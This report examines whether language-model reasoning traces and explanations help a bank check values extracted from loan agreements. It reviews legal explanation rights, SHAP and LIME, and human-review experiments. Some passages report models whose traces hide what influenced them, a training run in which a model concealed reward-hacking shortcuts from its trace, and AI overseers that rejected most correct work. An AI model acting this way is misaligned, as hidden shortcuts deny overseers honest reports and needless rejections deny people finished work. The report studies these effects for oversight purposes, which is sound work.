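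According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

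This explains a decision, so it doesn't match any single row of the table. Suppose a lender's model reads a monthly income of 4,200 as 2,400, and the loan is refused. A useful explanation would be that software read the income from the applicant's March payslip and recorded 2,400, which was below the lender's minimum. The applicant could immediately see the error. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The extracted value and its evidence span would probably do this better than several paragraphs of the model's reasoning about payslip layouts.

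Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, therefore takes precedence for the automated decisions it covers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR right requires a concise and intelligible account of how the person's data led to the result, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A lender that sent a refused applicant a raw reasoning trace could fall short for the same reason.

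In guidance for US banks, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention interpretability as one way to assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. They suggest that for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. This is optional, and the guidance excludes generative AI.

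None of these rules requires a reasoning trace. The FRC's audit guidance mentions a visible chain of thought as a possible aid for auditors but doesn't require one. An organisation may have good reasons to keep traces, but they may not satisfy section 8 or Article 86.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, adapts a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's score. The contribution of feature i is

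φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summing over every set S of features that leaves out i.

In this formula, n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the model's average score given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is added. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP therefore adds the features in every possible order and averages each feature's effect over those orders.

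Suppose a small classifier scores each date in a loan agreement on how likely it is to be the maturity date. It uses two features: whether the words "Maturity Date" are nearby, and whether the date is later than the signing date. Both are true of 30 June 2029.

| What the classifier knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| The label is nearby | 0.60 |
| The date is later than signing | 0.20 |
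| Both | 0.90 |

The label adds 0.50 if it comes first (0.60 − 0.10) and 0.70 if it comes second (0.90 − 0.20), so its contribution is the average, 0.60. The later date adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, for an average of 0.20. The two contributions add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

If the classifier also used the page number, and SHAP attributed most of its output to "page 12", a reviewer could suspect that the bank's test agreements all followed one template, in which case the classifier might fail on other layouts. But SHAP couldn't reveal the amendment to the disputed loan, because none of the features represents it.

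LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula that roughly matches the scores near the original case, and its weights show which features mattered. The result depends partly on how the software alters the input.

Both methods are much harder to use on a language model that reads a whole contract. Two features have four combinations and 20 have about a million, but a 137-page agreement has tens of thousands of words. Software has to sample the combinations or group the words into blocks, and removing blocks produces strange contracts with missing definitions. The output is also harder to explain, because a classifier returns one score while a language model writes a long answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Software can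 estimate what influenced each token, but hundreds of separate lists of influences don't give a reviewer a usable reason for the answer. Drapeau similarly argues that SHAP and LIME suit models whose inputs and outputs have a tractable relationship, and that large language models are a different problem.

A short extracted value is easier to explain than a long answer. The bank could hide one page at a time and see whether the model still returns 30 June 2029. This takes 137 extra runs for one agreement, so it makes more sense for a disputed value than for daily work. If the date is on both page 12 and page 40, hiding either page alone changes nothing, so the test wrongly suggests that neither matters. SHAP also tests the document with both pages hidden, and would give each page half the credit.

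### Testing whether a trace is faithful

A reasoning trace seems to avoid these difficulties because it is already in plain language, but Drapeau argues that a model asked to explain its reasoning just produces more output, which may not describe the computation behind the answer. He thinks a plausible account can be worse than none if it creates confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the input and checking whether the trace mentions its influence. The bank could try this with 200 agreements. Staff run each agreement twice, once normally and once with an extra line in the prompt that gives a false maturity date from "the old database". The false date must appear nowhere in the agreement, so if the model returns that date, the extra line is almost certainly the cause. Suppose the model switches to the false date for 40 agreements,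 and 10 of those traces mention the old database as a reason. The traces then mentioned the influence in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer. The other 160 agreements are excluded because a trace needn't mention a line that had no effect.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) credits this finding with prompting much of the later research on faithfulness.

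Another method changes the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably had little effect on it. The results varied widely between tasks, but larger models generally depended less on their written reasoning.

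Those models wrote out their steps because a prompt told them to. Developers later trained reasoning models, which routinely write a long trace before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether these traces were more faithful by giving models hints about the answer. When a model used a hint, its trace disclosed this on average only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

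Since then, much of the research has moved to a more practical property, monitorability, or how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposed three kinds of test. Intervention tests plant an influence, process tests check whether the trace reveals the steps a task needs, and outcome-property tests check whether the trace reveals something about the result, such as an attempt to mislead.

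*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six of these tests to 12 models. A separate monitor read each trace without seeing the final answer. In the intervention tests, it had to detect, for example, that a science question came with a hint, or that stored information about the user had influenced the model's advice. In the test most similar to extraction, the model lacked information it needed, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would acknowledge the gap or give a misleading answer. A bank would also want to know whether a model found a guarantor in the agreement or made one up.

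### Why newer traces can reveal less

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that the leading models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer traces are usually more informative. Newer models aren't necessarily more monitorable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card, in which OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones, meaning that its traces contain less evidence of its misbehaviour.

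One likely reason is that stronger models need to write down less of their reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

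Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its trace. In reinforcement learning, software grades a model's attempts at a task and reinforces the behavior that earns high grades. Models sometimes earn a high grade through a shortcut, without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

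| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Terms related to shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the traces would have thought shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also quotes Google's comparison with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

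Grading the reasoning doesn't always have such a clear effect. OpenAI also accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning, and presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

Hiding the trace from the grader isn't a complete solution either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that traces also become less informative when the reward doesn't match what the developers want. Another possible cause it lists is that the same model writes both the trace and the graded answer, so habits it learns for one may affect the other. For example, if a bank trains its own extraction model and rewards confident wording, the model may keep guessing dates but stop writing that they are guesses.

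### When the customer sees only a summary

A bank that uses a hosted model may not see the trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what vendors offered in May 2026, according to their documentation. OpenAI provided reasoning summaries and a token count, but not the original text. Anthropic offered the full text, a model-written summary or nothing, and returned nothing by default for its Fable and Mythos models. Google displayed the model's thinking in its Agent Studio console. Anthropic also had a setting that let the model skip reasoning on some requests, so there might be no trace for a simple field.

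Summarizing a trace can also lose information. If the trace mentions the amendment on page 131 but the summary leaves it out, the reviewer can't tell that the model found it. The bank should therefore label summaries as summaries in its records. It should also be careful when testing them for faithfulness, because a planted date missing from the summary may have been in the trace.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) helps locate such failures by dividing monitoring into five successive conditions, each with an indicator that tracks whether it holds. If several indicators show a problem, monitoring first failed at the earliest unmet condition. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, and a weak monitor may miss it even when the trace is informative. For the disputed loan, the bank should first find out whether the model wrote anything about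 page 131, then whether the summary kept it, and only then ask why the reviewer missed it.

### What an incomplete trace is good for

Traces can be useful even if they leave a lot out. In *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a stronger model on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the traces than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The paper leaves open whether the traces were fully faithful, but reports that the stronger model often stated outright in them how it intended to subvert the task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise describes reading traces as potentially far more effective than watching behaviour alone.

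*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. A language model can do only a limited number of computing steps in sequence before it writes the next token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of the reasoning must pass through the trace.

The argument is weakest for simple extraction, because a model can copy a currency code from page 1 without writing any reasoning, and any reasoning it does write may have played no part in the answer. It is stronger for an interest rate that depends on a table of margins, the borrower's debt ratio and two amendments. Even there, the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down seems to be growing.

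Extraction has an advantage over many other tasks, though, because people can check much of the trace against the page. If the model writes that page 131 changes the maturity date to 2031, a reviewer can look at page 131, whether or not that sentence describes what produced the answer. Software could also flag any record where the trace mentions a different maturity date from the one the model returned. But checking the trace can't reveal a passage it never mentions. If the trace covers only page 12, every statement in it can be true and the reviewer still won't learn about the amendment on page 131.

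Leng and colleagues trained a small model to write its reasoning traces in a fixed format, with a name, inputs and outputs for each step. The model's main task was to extract values from patient notes and use them in medical calculations, some based on formulas and others on lists of rules. The fixed format let software check, for example, whether the model had evaluated every rule it listed.

| Check on the trace | Traces that failed | Right answers when the check failed | Right answers when it passed |
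|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rule results added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Arithmetic in the formula correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

Answers that skipped a rule were right less than half as often as the others, so a skipped rule was a useful warning. Errors in the written arithmetic barely predicted whether the final answer was wrong. Some may have been too small to matter because the scoring allowed a margin of error, and the final answer may also not have depended on the written calculation. Answers that passed a check still needed review, because most of the rule-based answers that passed were wrong.

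The bank could ask the model for a similar format, listing every maturity date it found, every clause that changes one, and the date it chose, with a page number for each. Software could then search for each quotation and compare the list with the results of its own search for words such as "amended" and "replaced". This could expose an amendment missing from the list, though it wouldn't prove that the trace was faithful.

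### Whether asking for reasoning improves extraction

Reasoning might still be useful if it made the extracted values more accurate. Oami, Okada and colleagues tested this in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), using three models from 2024 and 36 papers on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a plain prompt with one that began "Let's think step by step" and one that told the model to find problems in its answer and improve it. The table shows the share of background items, such as study design and patients' characteristics, that they rated free of error.

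| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.2% | 91.7% |

The step-by-step prompt made almost no difference, and self-review helped slightly. The scoring was lenient, because a background item counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right.

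For outcomes, such as the number of deaths in each group, self-review raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 27.8% to 63.0%. Most of the gain came from filling in values it had missed. In the first of three sessions, its missing values fell from 136 to 73, out of 208 items. The same prompt didn't help the other two models in that session. ChatGPT-4o's errors rose from 77 to 91 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 31 to 47. Self-review also increased the average time for outcomes from 19–46 seconds per paper to 53–107 seconds.

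These models are now old, and reasoning models don't need a prompt to think step by step. But training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it better at extraction. Leng and colleagues tested three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on formula calculations from patient notes, a task that begins with finding the right values in the notes. The ordinary version got 56.4% right, while two versions trained for reasoning got 44.8% and 36.9%. On competition mathematics, the ordinary version got 11.8%, while the same two reasoning versions got 45.3% and 53.4%.

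Good evidence on the latest models is scarce. Hübers and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 with reasoning sorted legal documents far better than a much smaller model without it, but that comparison changed both the model and the reasoning. A fair test would use one model on the same documents and change only the amount of reasoning.

The bank can run this test itself, since some vendors let customers adjust how much a model reasons. As with a new model version, it only has to check the fields where the answers differ. Suppose the bank tests one field in each of 3,400 agreements and the answers differ on 40. More reasoning gives the right value for 28 of these, and less reasoning for the other 12. If the setting had no effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The net gain is 16 correct values, or 0.47% of the fields, which is nearly as large as the bank's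 general error limit. That is probably worth paying for, even if nobody reads the traces.

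## Whether explanations and reasoning traces help reviewers find errors

The bank's reviewers may still want to read the traces if this helps them catch wrong values. A review screen could show them the whole source document, a few passages from it, the trace the model wrote before answering, or an explanation a model wrote afterwards.

A model's later explanation of an answer can omit reasoning that was in its trace and affected the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted made-up reasoning into models' traces. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the inserted reasoning in more than 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints. Results from an experiment on traces therefore may not apply to later explanations, or vice versa.

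### Checking fields with a document, passages or an explanation

The experiment closest to the bank's situation is by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They recruited 162 members of the US public to check values that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 values, such as the location of a study or its main finding. The model had extracted every value correctly, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong values and substituted these for 30% of the correct ones on average.

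Each group of 54 people had one kind of support. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the extracted value and the field's name. The third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
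| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Values accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong values caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right values rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues show error detection only in a chart, so the last two rows are estimates calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the values were wrong.

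Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But someone who accepted every value would have been right 70% of the time without catching any errors. The explanation group came fairly close to accepting every value, and caught significantly fewer wrong values than either of the other groups. They were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups, at about 4 on a five-point scale.

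The model wrote these explanations afterwards, under instructions to justify the extracted value. For some wrong values, the explanations gave reasons against the value instead, and the researchers kept them. Participants didn't know about the instructions and had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not. They also couldn't open the article. The experiment therefore shows what happens when reviewers get a mostly one-sided explanation that looks like an independent check, instead of the source.

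The passages worked well in the experiment, but they may work less well on real errors. Most of the wrong values in the experiment were made up, so the article presumably contained little to support them. For the bank's disputed loan, the same search would probably find the sentence on page 12 that gives the outdated maturity date, and a reviewer who saw only that sentence would accept the date.

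The kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that explanations do the most harm on fields that take the most effort to check.

If these figures held for the 30,000 fields in the bank's review queue, reviewers given explanations would spend about 63 fewer hours than reviewers given passages, but would miss about 640 more of the 1,600 errors. They may not hold, because the participants weren't trained reviewers, the articles were far shorter than a loan agreement, and only about 5% of the values in the bank's queue are wrong.

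### Explanations beside the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no clear increase in over-reliance when people could see both an explanation and the evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims each, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents, and had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

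One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty. The AI wrote both kinds of explanation to account for a verdict it had already given.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
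| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so the explanations may still have done some harm.

The results probably differ mainly because participants in the fact-checking experiment had the evidence as well as an explanation, while those in the extraction experiment had an explanation but not the article. About 64% of the fact-checking participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

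The explanations also differed. Those in the fact-checking study quoted the evidence and named the document each quotation came from, so a reader could check them. The researchers had also edited the explanations for consistency and completeness. Some participants said they had noticed a mistake because an explanation did not match the evidence.

The choices offered to participants may also have mattered, because a doubtful participant could ask for more research without having to declare the AI wrong. A low certainty score gave everyone another reason for caution. Neither experiment varied all these factors, so their individual effects are unknown.

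The results are compatible if explanations do most of their harm when they replace the source. But the last row of the table shows that people with explanations opened less of the evidence. This did no measurable harm with two documents per claim, but in a 137-page agreement, the page a reviewer doesn't open could be the one with the amendment. Warren and colleagues also caution that people may be less likely to notice selective quotation in longer documents. They cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources, so the bank's review screen should show the relevant page from the start.

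### Highlights that speed up review

Highlights can make reviewers faster but worse at catching errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks where its reasoning uses each fact. The marks appear on screen as coloured highlights.

The researchers asked 63 students to each check ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw the reasoning with highlights, and others saw the same reasoning without them.

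| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve reviewers' accuracy over a whole dataset. By their figures, highlights help whenever more than about 75% of the answers are right. About 95% of the values in the bank's queue are right, so highlights would raise its reviewers' overall accuracy from about 78% to 83%.

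The bank would still end up with a worse database. With highlights, its reviewers would miss about 720 of the 1,600 errors, compared with 440 without them. Adding the 400 errors that nobody reviews brings the total to about 1,120 with highlights, which is over the bank's general limit of 1,000, and 840 without. Overall accuracy counts missed errors and wrongly rejected correct values equally, but a wrongly rejected value usually just gets a second look, whereas a missed error stays in the records.

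The groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so the percentages are uncertain. The model also generated the highlights itself, so the result may not apply to highlights that software has checked against the document.

### Original traces compared with later explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared explanations and reasoning traces directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave five groups of 25 people with a high-school education answers to science and maths questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Most participants could not solve the questions themselves, and participants had no other way to check the answers.

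| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Original trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Later explanation in favour | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Later explanation for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers caught can be calculated from the other two columns. Someone who guessed would catch 50% of the wrong ones.

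The original trace made people more willing to accept right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. A later explanation in favour of the answer had much the same effect. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the explanation that argued both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their data support this only weakly, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six percentage points could easily be chance. People who saw the original trace were also right just as often overall as those who saw the two-sided explanation.

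Explanations that argue both sides are still worth testing on extracted data, where a reviewer can check each argument against the page. For the disputed loan, the argument against 2029 would be the amendment on page 131, so the method would help only if the model found that amendment.

Readers are also poor at noticing what a line of reasoning leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. They altered sound reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail, then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

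| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 16% |
| Important step missing | 39% |
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |

Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "obvious", cut the odds of spotting an error by roughly 40%. AI models given the same task also missed omissions more often than other errors, and omissions were the most common fault in six models' unedited reasoning.

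These percentages come from moral questions, which can't be settled by checking a source page, so they don't predict how often the bank's reviewers would notice a gap. But gaps were the fault people noticed least often, and a trace that discusses only page 12 of the disputed loan has one.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

A reviewer who rejects more values will usually catch more errors, but that doesn't make them better at telling right from wrong. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong values from right ones. The decision criterion, written c, measures how readily the reviewer rejects anything at all. If H is the share of wrong values that a reviewer rejects and F is the share of right values that they reject, then

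d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, 98% about 2, and 16% about −1. The reviewer leans towards rejecting when c is negative and towards accepting when it is positive.

Suppose Anna rejects 84% of wrong values and 16% of right ones, while Ben rejects 98% of wrong values and 50% of right ones. Both have a sensitivity of 2, but Anna's criterion is 0 and Ben's is −1. Ben catches more errors only because he is more suspicious, and he sends half of the correct values back to be rechecked.

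In the extraction experiment, estimated sensitivity changed little, from about 2.0 with the full article to 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. The estimated criterion was about 0.3 with the article and 0.1 with passages, but 1.2 with explanations. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept the AI's extractions.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not solve the bank's problem. People in the explanation group had only the explanations to go on, and many of the errors they caught may have been values that the model's own explanations gave reasons to reject. More suspicious reviewers might have rejected more values at random.

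### AI overseers that reject correct work

Some organisations have a second AI model check the first one's output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as overseers on 19 tasks and analysed 4,551 judgements. They found that a persuasive account of the first model's work made the overseers too sceptical, rather than gullible as might be expected.

In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. An assistant recommends a restaurant, and the overseer accepts or rejects the recommendation after reading customer reviews. The restaurant either meets every requirement or fails exactly one. When it fails, one of the reviews always reveals the problem.

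The researchers varied how much the assistant appeared to have checked. Some recommendations came with no trace, some with four short steps, and some with a separate step for each requirement. The longest trace also included a claim that the assistant had rechecked one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement the restaurant failed. A template produced all the traces, so the checks they described were not a record of any model's reasoning.

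Overseers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, with or without a trace. In 98% of those cases they also named the requirement that the restaurant failed. The trace did change how often some overseers rejected correct recommendations.

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, no trace | Correct work rejected, longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
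| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| The two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

The rates for the two frontier models in the test, Claude versions 4.6 and 4.7 (since replaced by newer ones), rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. Across all five models, sensitivity rose from 2.42 without a trace to 2.68 with the longest trace, while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the overseers had become too ready to reject, not because they had become worse at finding errors.

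Labeling each review with the restaurant's name prevented some false rejections. In half of the tests, the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, and about 60% of the false rejections in those tests cited this as a reason. When the researchers added the names, that reason disappeared, and Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate with the longest trace fell from 96% to 65%. The trace still had a large effect, since the model's rate with names but no trace was only 25%. Some overseers seem to have treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it.

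Confidence scores wouldn't have exposed the worst case, because Qwen3-Next-80B's self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

If an AI overseer rejected 96% of the 28,400 correct values in the bank's queue, people would have to recheck about 27,000 of them, and the overseer would save almost no work. The bank should therefore test any overseer on values known to be correct as well as on known errors. It should also label every evidence span with its document and loan, which takes little effort.

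The experiment is weaker evidence about missed errors. Restaurant reviews are much simpler than contracts, and Chen and colleagues always put the disproving evidence in front of the overseer, whereas the difficulty in the disputed loan is finding page 131. Their result shows that a confident trace didn't make these models ignore evidence they could see, but a trace might still discourage an overseer from searching for evidence it can't see. No people reviewed the same tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a human would have reacted the same way.

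### Traces built for step-by-step checks

Leng and colleagues' traces look like simple computer programs, although a computer can't run them. Their fixed format lets software check for skipped rules. For a medical risk score, the trace first lists the scoring rules. Then, for each rule, separate steps extract the patient's value, convert its units if necessary, and decide whether the rule applies. A final step adds up the points.

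The researchers first trained their model on examples in this format, many of them written by Claude models, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. The format didn't reduce accuracy. The model got 83.6% of formula calculations right, compared with 75.9% for a version trained in the same way to reason in ordinary prose. On calculations based on lists of rules, the figures were 43.2% and 38.4%.

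A skipped rule was a useful warning sign, but based on the published rates, checking for skipped rules caught only about a fifth of the wrong answers on rule-based calculations.

In a second kind of audit, software learns which sequences of steps are common and flags unusual ones, without needing a person to write the checks or supply the correct answers. On formula calculations, the model was right 72% of the time when its sequence of steps was among the least typical third, and up to 97% when it was among the most typical third. On rule-based calculations, the figures were 32% and 57%.

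Both audits can work on a model that has seen the format only in examples in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got 43% of rule-based calculations right when it passed the check for skipped rules and 18% when it failed. The audit for unusual sequences worked less well on this model. For rule-based calculations, its more typical traces were right less often than its unusual ones, though this may have been chance.

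Most of these checks look only at the structure of the trace, which is their main weakness for extraction. If the model takes last year's blood test from a patient's notes instead of this year's, it can complete every step in the right order and still produce a wrong score. Leng and colleagues attribute most errors in formula calculations to extracting the wrong value or calculating incorrectly. A bank would therefore need to audit the trace's structure and also search the document for each quoted value.

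A trace can also fail a check when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on school maths problems whose steps software could verify. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Models trained on partly scrambled traces produced no valid traces of their own, yet they were almost as accurate as models trained on clean ones. According to the paper, an invalid trace doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. When a value fails an audit, the bank has better reason to send it to a reviewer than to delete it.

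### Evidence from professional reviewers

We found no experiment in which professional auditors or data reviewers checked extracted values with and without explanations, although one may exist. The participants in the studies discussed in this section were students or recruits from online platforms. Professionals know the documents better and have more at stake, which should make them harder to mislead. But they also do the work for hours at a time, which could make them more tempted to rely on a quick explanation.

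The closest study is *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), in which 71 auditors looked for failures in generative AI systems rather than errors in extracted data. They found significantly more successful attacks on those systems when AI agents helped them. In the later stages, they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. This suggests that people in an auditing role can also rely heavily on AI output, though the study doesn't show how often they accepted something wrong.

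The bank could run the missing experiment with its own reviewers. In half of the reviews, the screen would show only the source page, and in the other half it would also show the original trace. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 65%, the bank would need about 330 wrong values for each version of the screen, or more if some reviewers are much better than others. Each reviewer would use both versions, on different agreements, so that a few careless people don't distort the comparison.

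Planted errors won't work well for testing whether traces help reviewers. If staff change a correct maturity date from 2031 to 2029, the model's trace will still support 2031 and reveal the error. The bank needs real errors with the traces the model wrote for them, and its review log already contains these. If reviewers catch 75% of the 1,600 errors in the queue, the bank will have 1,200 wrong values to show to different reviewers, mixed in with a much larger number of correct ones. Because these errors have already been caught once, they will probably be easier to spot than the ones still in the database.
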